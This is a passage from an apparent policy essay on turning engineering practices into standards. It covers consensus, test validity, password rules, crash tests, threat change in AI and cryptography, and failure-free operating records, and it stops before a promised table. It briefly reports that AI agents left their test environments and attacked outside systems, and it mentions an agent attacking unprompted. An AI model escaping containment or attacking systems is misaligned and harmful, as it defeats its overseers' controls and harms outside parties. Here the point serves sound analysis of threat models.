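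Commercial interests are a related problem. A large manufacturer can pay engineers to attend years of meetings, while a small user of its products usually cannot. The manufacturer may then press for a rule that its products already meet, or for one too weak to cost it anything. The 2023 survey offers only weak evidence of this. Respondents from labs were less keen than academics to notify a government before releasing a powerful model (0.5 against 1.5), and less keen than the other respondents to pause development when a model shows dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9). With so few respondents, neither difference was statistically significant. Lab staff may also know of practical difficulties that outsiders overlook.

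### The T.J. Hooper

Practitioners can sincerely agree on a careless practice. The best-known legal example is the American tugboat case mentioned earlier, *The Tj Hooper* (Hand, 1932), which was decided on appeal. In March 1928 the tugs Hooper and Montrose were towing barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when two of the barges sank off the New Jersey coast in an easterly gale. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews could not hear the storm warnings. According to Petersen's summary for law students, *The T.J. Hooper*, the crews of four other tugs in the area heard the warnings by radio and anchored safely in the Delaware harbour.

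According to the trial decision in *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), the tugs' owner argued that the weather had not looked bad until the boats were far past the breakwater where they could have sheltered. That defence assumed a captain only had to read the sky and the barometer. But the trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they lacked radio receivers, and the appeal court agreed.

The cargo owners had little support from custom. In the part of the opinion that Whitney reproduces for an economics course, Hand notes that only one company supplied its tugs with receivers. The others relied on sets that belonged to the crew and were "partly a toy". But an adequate receiver was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and obviously a great protection. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but he refused to make custom the measure because a whole trade may be too slow to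 adopt a new device. Some precautions are so important, he wrote, that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, an index of later citations, shows that courts were still quoting the opinion around 2000, in disputes over a train derailment and a temperature-controlled shipment.

The facts were less extreme than that sentence suggests. One company in the trade already supplied radios, so the court did not have to invent a precaution that nobody used. The case is still a strong objection to relying on agreement alone, because a vote among the tug companies in 1928 might well have gone against compulsory radios. Hand looked instead at what a receiver cost, how reliable it was and how much it protected the barges. The four tugs that reached shelter are a small sample, but unlike a count of the companies that carried radios, they are evidence about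 the radios' effect.

The fact that everybody follows a practice does not show that it works, just as the fact that people customarily omit a precaution does not show that it is unnecessary.

### What agreement is good for

One good argument for consensus is that a voluntary standard protects people only if firms adopt it, and NIST observes that firms adopt standards they find useful and practicable. The people who must apply a rule are also the most likely to notice that a test damages a valve or that no supplier makes a required part. NIST considers it well established that open, consensus-driven work produces technically sound and independent standards. This is plausible, at least where committees take objections as seriously as Resnick recommends, but NIST does not compare these standards with ones written in other ways.

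Practitioners may agree that a standard is desirable and still lack the knowledge to write one. In its priorities for AI, NIST lists techniques for explaining an AI system's output among the topics where a standard would be helpful but significant foundational research is still needed.

How much agreement is enough therefore depends on what a committee wants to codify. Agreement is nearly sufficient for terminology, because a definition works when people use the word in the same way. For a safety measure, no percentage is enough, and the quality of the agreement matters more than its size. Practitioners should have accepted a specific version of the practice, outsiders should have had a chance to criticize it, and somebody should have answered the technical objections. If informed people still disagree after that, a legislator has good reason to wait or write a narrower rule. If they agree,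 the rule will be easier to introduce and will probably contain fewer obvious mistakes. But even if every boiler engineer supported the electronic monitor, the committee would still need tests or accident records to show that fewer boilers burst.

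## Can the effect of the practice be measured?

To learn whether the electronic valve monitor reduces harm, someone would have to compare accidents in plants with and without it. This is hard because few boilers burst in any year and the plants that buy monitors may also employ better engineers. Counting the plants that have fitted a monitor and keep it switched on is much easier, but it only shows whether firms carry out the practice.

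*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) similarly distinguishes between a standard's use and its effect. Studying how people use a standard can help a committee improve it, but identifying its causal effect requires a suitable comparison group and some way to account for everything else that changed. Randomised trials can be extremely expensive, though evaluators can sometimes work cheaply with existing data. Many committees will have figures on use but none on effect, and they can easily mistake the figures on use for evidence of effect.

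### What makes a measure valid

Whether a measure of effect counts as validated depends on four properties.

Repeatability means that the same laboratory gets nearly the same result when it retests the same item under the same conditions. Reproducibility means that other laboratories, with their own staff and equipment, also get nearly the same result. If one laboratory finds that a relief valve opens at 10.0 bar every time and another finds that the same valve opens at 10.8 bar every time, the test is repeatable but poorly reproducible. If the legal limit were 10.5 bar, whether the valve passed would depend on which laboratory the manufacturer chose.

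A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, gives the example of a benchmark that records how accurately an AI system answers mathematics problems, when people cite the scores as evidence of mathematical reasoning. The valve test has a similar weakness if the laboratory uses clean steam, because the valves that stick in service are full of deposits.

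A test has predictive validity if its scores predict what happens in use. If the valve test has it, the valves with the best scores should fail least often over the following years. Only records from real plants can confirm this, so predictive validity is usually the last of the four that anyone establishes. It is also the most important one for a safety rule. Weighing the valves, for example, would give repeatable and reproducible figures that are unrelated to whether the valves open.

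### A test that is usually right

Even a valid test makes mistakes, and their consequences depend on how a rule uses the result. Suppose inspectors have a quick test that flags 80% of dangerous boilers (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of safe ones (its specificity). They apply it to 1,000 boilers, of which 50 are dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
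| Cleared | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged boilers are dangerous, or about 30%. A rule to scrap every flagged boiler would destroy more than two safe ones for each dangerous one, and a rule to certify every cleared boiler as safe would certify ten dangerous ones. The test is still useful, because 5% of the whole group is dangerous but only about 1.2% of the boilers it clears are.

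A sensible rule would be to give the flagged boilers a slower, more thorough inspection. Inspectors would then open 135 boilers instead of 1,000 and could find 40 of the 50 dangerous ones. Missing the other ten might be tolerable if a bad boiler only leaks, but not if it can kill 58 people, as the one in Brockton did.

The same test would support different rules where dangerous boilers are more common. If 500 of the 1,000 boilers were dangerous, the test would flag 450, of which 400 would be dangerous, so scrapping the flagged boilers would look much more reasonable. But 100 of the 550 cleared boilers would also be dangerous, so a clean result would give little assurance. Sensitivity and specificity alone cannot justify a rule, because a legislator also needs to know roughly how common the danger is among the systems the rule will cover.

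Somebody also has to establish the 80% and the 90% by testing boilers whose true condition is known from a better method. If 50 of those boilers were dangerous and the test caught 40, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Repeating the test on the same boiler may not help, because an instrument that cannot detect a crack today will probably miss it tomorrow.

### How the password rules became standard

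Many people have had to choose passwords with a capital letter, a digit and a symbol, and replace them every few months. Press accounts trace both rules to an appendix that Bill Burr wrote at NIST. Reilly (2017), in *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*, dates the appendix to 2003 and credits it with the advice to change passwords every 90 days.

The document does not support this claim. NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* first appeared in June 2004. The earlier date may come from a December 2003 White House budget office memo that, according to a NIST bulletin (2004), called for the guidance. The guideline's appendix has no 90-day rule, and users in its worked examples change their passwords every two or ten years. Regular password expiry was already an old practice by 2004.

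The appendix mainly offers a way to estimate, in bits of entropy, how hard a password is to guess. A password with 30 bits is supposed to be as hard to guess as one drawn from 2³⁰ equally likely possibilities. For passwords that people choose themselves, NIST started from experiments in which the mathematician Claude Shannon had asked people to guess the next letter of an English text. It assigned 4 bits to the first character and 2 bits to each of the next seven. It added 6 bits for a rule requiring capitals and non-alphabetic characters, and up to 6 more for a check against a dictionary of common passwords.

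An eight-character password that satisfied both rules therefore scored 4 + 14 + 6 + 6 = 30 bits. At the stricter of the two security levels that allowed passwords, an attacker could have at most a 1 in 16,384 (2¹⁴) chance of guessing a given user's password during its lifetime. This calculation, which looks like a performance requirement, let a system allow about 65,000 wrong guesses (2³⁰ ÷ 2¹⁴ = 2¹⁶) and still comply.

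NIST acknowledged that it had little evidence for its password guideline. It had few data on the passwords people chose, because administrators were reluctant to share them, and it called its method a "very rough rule of thumb". It also predicted that users would satisfy the character rules in the easiest way, with a capital at the start and a symbol at the end. According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, Burr had looked for empirical data, found none, and was under pressure to finish. Many government and company policies nevertheless drew on the guideline.

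### Testing the password rules

In October 2010, researchers presented two tests of these practices at a conference in Chicago. Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues examined the entropy score in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*. They used a list of more than 32 million passwords that an attacker had stolen from the company RockYou and posted online. They ranked the passwords in one part of the list by popularity, then used this ranking to guess a separate set of a million passwords.

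NIST's formula gives 16 bits to a policy that requires only seven characters. At the lower security level, where the attacker's permitted chance of success is 1 in 1,024 (about 0.097%), the policy can allow 64 guesses, which cracked 3.21% of the passwords. With a minimum of nine characters, the formula allowed 724 guesses, which cracked 7.19%. More of the longer passwords were cracked because the formula overestimated their strength and so allowed too many guesses.

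The formula fails because people choose some passwords far more often than others. An attacker tries "123456" and other favourites first, so early guesses succeed far more often than later ones, but the entropy score treats every guess as equally likely to succeed. The score was perfectly repeatable but had almost no predictive validity. Bonneau's *The science of guessing* later analysed data on almost 70 million Yahoo users and proposed different measures, because the older ones cannot be estimated from any sample of realistic size.

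The NIST guideline required a dictionary check, or something equivalent, at the stricter level, so the figures above are not an entirely fair test of it. Weir and colleagues therefore also simulated a ban on the 50,000 most popular passwords. The attacker still succeeded about nine times as often as the formula predicted, but the ban helped a great deal. Among passwords of seven or more characters, four guesses cracked nearly 1% without the ban, while 256 guesses cracked 0.058% with it. None of the stolen passwords came from corporate accounts, where people may choose more carefully.

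Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, studied the other habit, changing passwords regularly. Expiry is meant to shut out an attacker who has already learned a password. They obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 defunct accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to choose a new password every three months. They cracked at least one password in most of the accounts, and could use 7,752 accounts to test whether a later password can be worked out from an old one.

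The researchers wrote a program that applied small changes to the old password, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". They used four-fifths of the accounts to train it on which changes to try first, and tested it on the remaining fifth. With unlimited attempts, as when an attacker has a stolen password file, the most thorough version found the later password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds on average. Against a live login page, where a few mistakes may lock the account, a shorter list of changes broke 17% of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average.

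The university could verify compliance almost perfectly, because it suspended any account whose owner failed to change the password. But even complete compliance figures would not have shown that, in a large minority of accounts, the new password would hardly have delayed an attacker who knew an old one.

The study tested only accounts with a crackable password, which probably belonged to less careful users. If every excluded account had been immune, the attack would still have succeeded on about 31% of all accounts. Expiry did defeat this attack in the other 59% of the accounts tested. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable passwords from a system without expiry, so they could not test the suspicion that frequent changes make people choose weaker ones. Their evidence supports their conclusion that the merit of the practice was in question, but not a stronger one.

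### How NIST reversed the rules

*Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) reviewed the research and questioned whether the usual rules protect accounts against real attacks. NIST rewrote its password guidance in June 2017. According to Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers, the new text largely followed British government guidance from 2015. A comparison by the website Rolling Thunder Security lists the 2017 position as "should not impose" for character rules and "not required" for periodic password changes. Burr told the Wall Street Journal that summer that he regretted much of what he had done.

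The next revision, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), was stricter. It provides that systems "SHALL NOT impose other composition rules" and "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically". In NIST's usage, "shall not" forbids a practice to anyone who claims to conform, whereas "should not" only discourages it. Systems must still force a change when there is evidence that a password is compromised. They must also reject common or compromised passwords and require at least 15 characters where a password is the only protection. In an appendix, NIST replaces the entropy estimate with a simpler approach based mainly on length, and notes that phishing and keystroke logging work just as well against complex passwords.

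The evidence against the old rules is more mixed than this wording suggests. Weir and colleagues found that guessing soon became much less productive against passwords with a capital letter, although people who choose to add a capital may differ from those forced to by a rule. Neither 2010 study measured the overall effect of dropping the rules. The ban on the old rules is still defensible, because they burdened every user and blocking common passwords has a clearer benefit.

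Federal agencies needed guidance on passwords in 2004, so NIST could hardly have waited for perfect data. But its guideline included no way to test the formula, which was a guess. The best data became available only because a thief published them, and NIST took another seven years to change its advice. If it had required a few agencies to attack their own password files each year and report the results, it would probably have learned much sooner that the formula did not work.

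### Crash tests as a better case

Car crash tests come much closer to being a validated measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began rating cars for side-impact protection in 2003. In its original test, a moving barrier shaped like the front of a pickup or SUV struck the driver's side of a stationary car at 31 miles per hour. Instruments recorded the forces on two dummies inside, and the institute measured how far the side of the car caved in. Standardizing the barrier, speed and dummies lets different laboratories run nearly the same test.

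In 2011 the institute's researchers compared the ratings with deaths on American roads. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, they found that drivers of cars rated "good" were 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". The figure was 64% for cars rated "acceptable" and 49% for those rated "marginal". The risk of death fell with each step up the scale, which matters as much as the size of the difference. The institute was evaluating its own test, and buyers of safer cars may differ in ways that the adjustments missed, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain such a large and consistent effect.

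A good test can lose its value as manufacturers respond to it. In 2012 the institute introduced a frontal test that struck only the front corner on the driver's side. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had been rated "good" on the driver's side, and only one would have earned a "good" rating. Some manufacturers had evidently strengthened only the side that the institute tested. In the institute's side test, almost every new car eventually passed, but people continued to die in side crashes, so in 2021 the institute introduced a heavier and faster barrier.

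A law that refers to a crash test needs a way to change the test. It must also specify which harm it covers, because a car that protects its driver well can still be deadly to pedestrians.

### Practices that resist measurement

Some practices that engineers value highly, such as independent review, may never have a figure like the 70% for side impacts. An outside engineer who finds a flaw in a boiler design may prevent an explosion, but nobody can confirm that the explosion would have happened. Firms that pay for reviews are probably more careful in other ways too, and serious accidents are too rare for most comparisons between firms to be informative. Strictly requiring a measured effect would keep independent review out of every standard, which seems absurd. It would also favour practices that are easy to measure over those that depend on judgement.

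The usual reply is that a process requirement can cover such practices. A rule can require that the reviewer has no stake in the project and has access to the drawings and test records. It can also require the firm to answer each finding in writing before the boiler goes into service. An inspector can check all this without knowing how many lives it saves. The case for the rule then rests on a plausible mechanism and on experience of reviewers catching mistakes that the designers missed.

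This is a good reply, but password expiry shows why it shouldn't be accepted too easily. Expiry was also a process requirement with a plausible mechanism and many experienced supporters. Zhang and colleagues considered the general argument for it unquestionably sound and objected only that nobody had measured how much it hindered an attacker.

The effectiveness of review can be measured, at least in part. An organiser can plant known errors in a set of drawings and count how many the reviewers find. Giving the same drawings to two teams would show how much the result depends on the reviewers. Neither exercise proves that review prevents accidents, since planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. But a team that misses most of the planted errors is unlikely to provide much protection.

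Legislators can reasonably require an unmeasured practice if it has a credible mechanism, costs little compared with the possible harm, and does not displace a better practice. They should be slower to attach a pass mark to it or to treat compliance as proof of safety. The rule can also require firms to keep the records that a later study would need. For independent review, those records would include each finding, what the firm did about it, and any failure the reviewers missed.

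## Will the threat stay the same long enough?

A measurement of a practice's effect covers only the dangers that existed at the time. Turning the practice into a rule also means predicting that those dangers will stay much the same. Suppose a rule requires every boiler to have a valve that opens at 10 bar. The rule rests on the assumptions that excess pressure is what bursts boilers, that the pressure builds slowly enough for the valve to release it, and that nobody wedges the valve shut. These assumptions are the rule's threat model. If one of them stops being true, a boiler can burst even though the firm complies fully.

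### Natural hazards and adversaries

Natural hazards change slowly. Metal corrodes today much as it did in 1915, so a rule on the thickness of boiler plates can stay useful for decades. Conditions change when engineers build differently, as when typical boiler pressures more than doubled between 1850 and 1890. But the people who raise the pressure know they are doing it and can tell the committee.

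An adversary can read the rule and work around it. If a standard requires websites to lock an account after five wrong passwords, an attacker can try four common passwords on each of a million accounts. The lock still stops anyone from making thousands of guesses at one account, but it will probably prevent fewer break-ins in its third year than in its first. A study done before the rule could not show this decline, because attackers had no reason yet to avoid the lock.

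### The timing test

A committee can compare how long its threat model must stay accurate with how long the threat takes to change materially. The model must stay accurate from the day the committee settles on it until a revised text replaces the rule. A change is material if a firm that complies no longer gets the intended protection. If the threat changes that much before publication, the rule is out of date from the start. If it does so between publication and revision, the rule helps for a while and then gives false assurance.

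The international standards bodies' rules make the first period fairly easy to estimate. In October 2026 ISO replaced its development tracks with the single 36-month limit mentioned earlier. Under the ISO/IEC directives, committees are supposed to aim for the shortest possible time. However, the 36 months exclude any time laboratories spend comparing test results, as well as an optional preliminary stage of up to 24 months, which committees can use for emerging technologies not yet mature enough for a full project.

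Each published standard will also have a "stability date", and users can expect the text to remain unchanged until then. From May 2027 these dates replace ISO's system of periodic reviews. The committee chooses the date based on how mature the subject is, up to five years ahead for a first edition. Each time it confirms the text, it can extend the date by up to 12 years. It may start a revision earlier, but a revision is a new project with its own 36 months.

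A committee that spends three years writing a standard, waits five years and spends three more revising it relies on its original threat model for 11 years. If it starts the revision as soon as the directives allow, while national bodies are still commenting on the first edition, the total falls to about five and a half years, even if both projects take the full three years. Either period may be acceptable for boiler plates.

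### Nine doublings

For frontier AI, the best-known measure of change is the time horizon used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

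| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in 36 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 5.6 | about 48-fold |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4.2 months | 8.6 | about 380-fold |
| Anthropic | 4 months | 9 | 512-fold |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 12.3 | about 5,100-fold |

If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every four months, it would double nine times during a 36-month project, growing by a factor of 512. A committee that began when the best models could handle a one-hour task would finish when they could handle a 512-hour task, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. The one-year extension that ISO allows would add three more doublings and bring the factor to 4,096.

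These figures are extrapolated from a trend, and the table shows how much they vary with the choice of trend. METR also warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best model it had tested was already at that limit. Another nine doublings from there would mean tasks of about four working years, which nobody has tried to measure. There is a case for caution even without the full 512-fold increase, because if growth stopped after the first year of the project, models would still handle tasks eight times as long as when the committee started.

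Task length is also only a proxy for threat. A model might do serious harm by answering one question about a pathogen and none by doing a month of bookkeeping. A 50% success rate is enough for a thief who can try again, but not for one who goes to prison after the first failure. The danger also depends on who can use the model and on whether defenders have an equally good one. A 512-fold increase in task length could therefore make the threat far greater or only modestly greater.

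The threat can also change in kind. A committee might have assumed that harm begins with a malicious person directing the model, then had to reconsider after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that agents had left their test environments and attacked outside systems. Applying a growth factor to the original threat would not have led the committee to consider the model itself as a possible cause.

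Standards work on AI already lags behind the technology. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards, said in May 2026 that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate the earlier, predictive systems (GovCIO Media, *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, 2026). He added that most organisations still use those systems. A late standard can therefore still be useful, and a committee should apply the timing test to the specific systems it wants to cover, not to AI in general.

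### SHA-1 and its slow retirement

Cryptographers have always written standards against adversaries. SHA-1, one of their older standards, is a hash function that turns a message of any length into a 160-bit string, called a hash. Software that signs a document usually signs its hash. Two messages with the same hash are called a collision. An attacker who found a collision between two contracts could persuade a company to sign the harmless one and then attach the signature to the other. Finding a collision in a 160-bit hash function with no weakness takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts, which was out of reach when the US government standardised SHA-1 in 1995.

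In 2005 researchers announced a serious attack on this property. NIST responded in 2006 by urging a rapid move to SHA-2, a family of hash functions it had already standardised. It deprecated SHA-1 for new signatures in 2011 but was still telling federal agencies to stop using it for them in August 2015. According to SecurityWeek, the authorities that issue website certificates stopped using SHA-1 on 1 January 2017. The attack became practical that year, according to Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022). In December 2022 NIST set 31 December 2030 as the end date for all remaining protective uses, 25 years after the first serious attack.

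The delay was less serious than it looks, because the 2005 attack was theoretical. Users had about 12 years to move before anyone could carry it out, and a replacement was ready. Some uses of SHA-1 do not depend on resistance to collisions, and attacks on those uses became severe only later. Still, anyone who kept signing with SHA-1 after 2017 was relying on a threat model that researchers had publicly refuted. NIST had seen the danger early, so the main failure was in getting users to abandon the old standard.

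### SIKE and its sudden fall

SIKE's users had no such warning. SIKE was a candidate in the open competition that NIST launched in December 2016 to find public-key methods that a quantum computer could not break. It let two parties agree on a secret key over an open line. Its security depended on the difficulty of finding a secret map, called an isogeny, from one given elliptic curve to another.

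The cryptographers Jao and De Feo had published SIKE's underlying scheme in 2011. It resisted attack so well that SIKE's designers later reduced its parameter sizes. In July 2022, after three rounds of public review, NIST advanced SIKE and three other candidates to a fourth round, still intending to standardise one or two of them. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) describes what followed.

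Before the month was over, Castryck and Decru, two researchers in Leuven, had posted *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, which describes a way to recover the secret key. A SIKE public key reveals where the secret map sends certain points. Castryck and Decru combined this information with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 to test guesses about a small part of the key. Their program glues two curves together into a more complicated object, takes that object through a long chain of steps, and checks whether it splits into two curves again at the end. It does if the guess is right, and almost never does if the guess is wrong.

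An attacker can therefore find the key a digit or two at a time, checking each guess before moving on. In the smallest version of SIKE the key has 137 digits in base 3, which allows about 10⁶⁵ possibilities, but the basic form of the attack needs only around 300 tests and no quantum computer. A run took about 62 minutes on a single core of an ordinary server processor, an Intel Xeon at 2.6 GHz. The strongest version took 20 hours and 37 minutes to break, also without a quantum computer. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, noted that the same program could solve a $50,000 challenge from Microsoft in under five minutes.

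Attempts to repair SIKE failed, and its designers advised against using it. Other isogeny-based schemes survived because they do not publish the extra points that SIKE does.

The timing test could not have predicted this. The decisive theorem was 25 years old, and no trend in computing power suggested that a break would come in July 2022. Years without a successful attack are evidence of security, but weaker evidence than they seem if nobody has yet tried the right branch of mathematics.

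### How cryptographers codify anyway

NIST published three post-quantum cryptography standards in August 2024, nearly eight years after its call for candidates. The long competition was useful because it invited people to attack the candidates. Submitters had to list the known attacks on their schemes and estimate how much computation each would take, and outside researchers could then try to find better attacks. Researchers broke SIKE while it was still a candidate, so no federal agency had to replace it.

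NIST also avoids depending on a single assumption. ML-KEM, its first new standard for agreeing on keys, relies on hard problems about lattices. In March 2025 NIST chose a second method, HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, so that one mathematical breakthrough would be unlikely to defeat both. A rival, BIKE, had smaller keys and messages, but Alagic and colleagues explain that the security analysis of HQC was more mature and stable. A backup is useful only if products can switch to it, which is much easier for software written to use "an approved hash function" than for software with SHA-1 built into every part.

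NIST announces retirement dates for old algorithms. It gave manufacturers eight years' notice that, after 2030, the federal government may not buy cryptographic modules that still use SHA-1. Agencies may still need SHA-1 after that to handle information they protected with it earlier. A fixed date is less flexible than a case-by-case decision, but it gives manufacturers a reason to start work before an emergency.

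All this is easier because cryptographers separate the definition of security from the method of achieving it. NIST held all four candidates in the last round to the same formal definition, which roughly requires that an attacker who can have other messages decrypted still learns nothing about the one under attack. SIKE's failure changed the list of acceptable methods without changing that definition.

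Frontier AI developers can copy this only in part, because they have no equally precise definition of a safe model. Checking a claimed failure is also harder. Anyone with the right software could run Castryck and Decru's program and watch SIKE fail, but experts may disagree about whether a model's answer would have helped a criminal.

### The parts of a rule that can stay fixed

A committee can still write the stable parts of a rule for AI while the threat is changing. Definitions are the easiest. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a slide presentation from March 2026, lists terminology among the topics that urgently need standards and are ready for them. Evaluation methods are in the same group, but test datasets need more scientific work first. This division is sensible because a committee can describe how to run a fair test long before it knows which questions the test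 should contain.

A duty to reassess can also last as threats change. A rule might require a developer to review its safeguards before releasing a more capable model, and again within 30 days of learning about a new kind of attack. The people writing the rule don't have to predict the attack, but they do have to trust the developer to recognise it and assess it competently. The duty is therefore less useful where assessment methods are poor.

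Reporting formats can also stay the same when the threat changes. Whatever goes wrong, investigators will want to know when it happened, which system was involved, what harm followed and what the developer changed. NIST is editing a standard data format for AI incident reports in the joint ISO and IEC committee.

Lists of known attacks, pass marks and required filters will go out of date much faster. A committee can't update them through a correction, because the ISO/IEC directives reserve corrections for errors and ambiguities. But if a document needs frequent changes, the committee can ask for a special maintenance agency or publish the standard as a database. Legislators can leave these details to a separate text with its own review or expiry date.

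Even the stable parts need to allow for unexpected threats. If an incident form only has a field for who misused the system, a developer has nowhere to report an agent that attacked without being told to.

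## How much operating experience is enough?

If a threat is stable, last year's experience is a useful guide to next year's, but a committee still has to decide how much experience justifies a rule. The electronic valve monitor has run for two years at four plants, but those figures don't include most of what the committee needs to know.

A track record should state the practice's exposure, describe the operating conditions, list the failures found, and give some reason to believe that staff would have noticed any others. Exposure is how much opportunity the practice has had to fail, measured in hours, deployments or demands, which are the occasions when a safety device has to act. The monitor has eight plant-years of exposure, but if no valve stuck in that time, it has faced no demands.

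Firms can easily overestimate how many failures they would notice. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, lists several reasons: software faults disappear before anyone can reproduce them, backup equipment hides failures, minor failures go unreported, and some of the units sold sit in storage as spares. A comparison in Control Global, a trade magazine, suggests how large the errors can be. Vendors' certificates listed 2,900 years between dangerous failures for temperature transmitters, while a database of field failures showed 150. The vendors may have counted only faults inside the device, not bad wiring or installation, but a plant has to be safe with the device as installed.

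### The rule of three

A record without failures does not mean that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in each trial, and n independent trials pass without a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

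Surgeons were reporting new procedures with no deaths or no complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that they use the formula for series of more than 30 operations. If a surgeon has performed 100 operations without cutting a bile duct, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 per system-year requires 30,000 failure-free system-years, the value of n at which 3/n equals 1/10,000. The four plants would need 7,500 years to collect them, and a thousand plants would need 30. The monitor's eight plant-years are too few for the 3/n approximation, but the exact formula gives an upper bound on its failure rate of 31% a year.

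The required exposure also depends on how confident the committee wants to be. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the target rises to 46,000 system-years. At 70%, the level Analog Devices reports for the car industry standard ISO 26262, the target falls to 12,000. One observed failure raises the 95% requirement from 30,000 to about 47,000.

The upper bound can rank designs in the wrong order because it is not a best estimate of the failure rate. A new valve that has run 30 years without a failure has an upper bound of about 10% a year, and an old design with one failure in 3,000 years has a bound of about 0.16%, but the new valve may still be better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends including whatever else is known about the risk. This is good advice, but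 if the committee follows it, it should state how much of its conclusion comes from the record and how much from prior belief.

### When the arithmetic fails

The rule of three assumes independent trials. If a thousand monitors run the same software for a year, a fault in how it handles dates could disable all of them on one morning. Their thousand system-years would contain only one independent test of that date. A thousand new valves running for a year also provide little evidence about what corrosion does to a valve in its twentieth year.

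The formula also assumes that future conditions will match past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the example of software that stops performing its safety function when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The maintainer's operating records usually omit this mode, so a new customer whose equipment occasionally sends that combination will see failures that could not have been predicted from those records.

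In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. More operating hours in places with good reception would not have revealed the problem. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* concludes that hours may be the wrong unit for design faults, since one hour in the old environment can be as informative as a thousand. That goes a little far, because longer use usually brings more varied inputs, but the extra hours are useful because of that variety.

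Changes to the product cause the same difficulty. Correcting a fault in the monitor's software may introduce a worse one, so strictly speaking, the count of failure-free years restarts at zero.

### A billion hours without a failure

For some software, nobody could collect enough operating experience before putting it into service. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that this is not excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

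If software has run for t₀ hours of testing without a failure, an observer with no prior opinion should put its probability of surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). The software therefore has an even chance of running for as long again. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first have seen a billion, or about 114,000 years. An observer with strong prior confidence could accept less testing, but most of the assurance would then come from that confidence and not from the test.

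NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single unit to fail, or 114 years for the first failure if they ran 10,000 units at once. They can rarely afford to run more than ten.

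Removing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the frequent ones get fixed early and those that remain rarely show up. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from experimental data on one small program that its developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also examined the argument that a product is safe because its makers used a successful method, which is close to what a standards committee wants to know. If an observer starts with no opinion about a method and it then succeeds in all n of its uses, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, there is still a one in ten chance that the next product falls short. Even this estimate assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones.

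Others later cited the paper as if it had set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. For example, faster computers now allow far more simulated testing, though the simulation may be unrealistic or the program that checks the answers may be wrong. They were more troubled that engineers still did not collect evidence on how well recommended practices work.

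### "Proven in use" under IEC 61508

Less demanding claims are within reach. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, lets a firm rely on the operating history of a component whose makers did not follow the standard's development rules. It calls such a component "proven in use". The evidence needed depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4. Ladkin and Littlewood give these figures for a record without failures:

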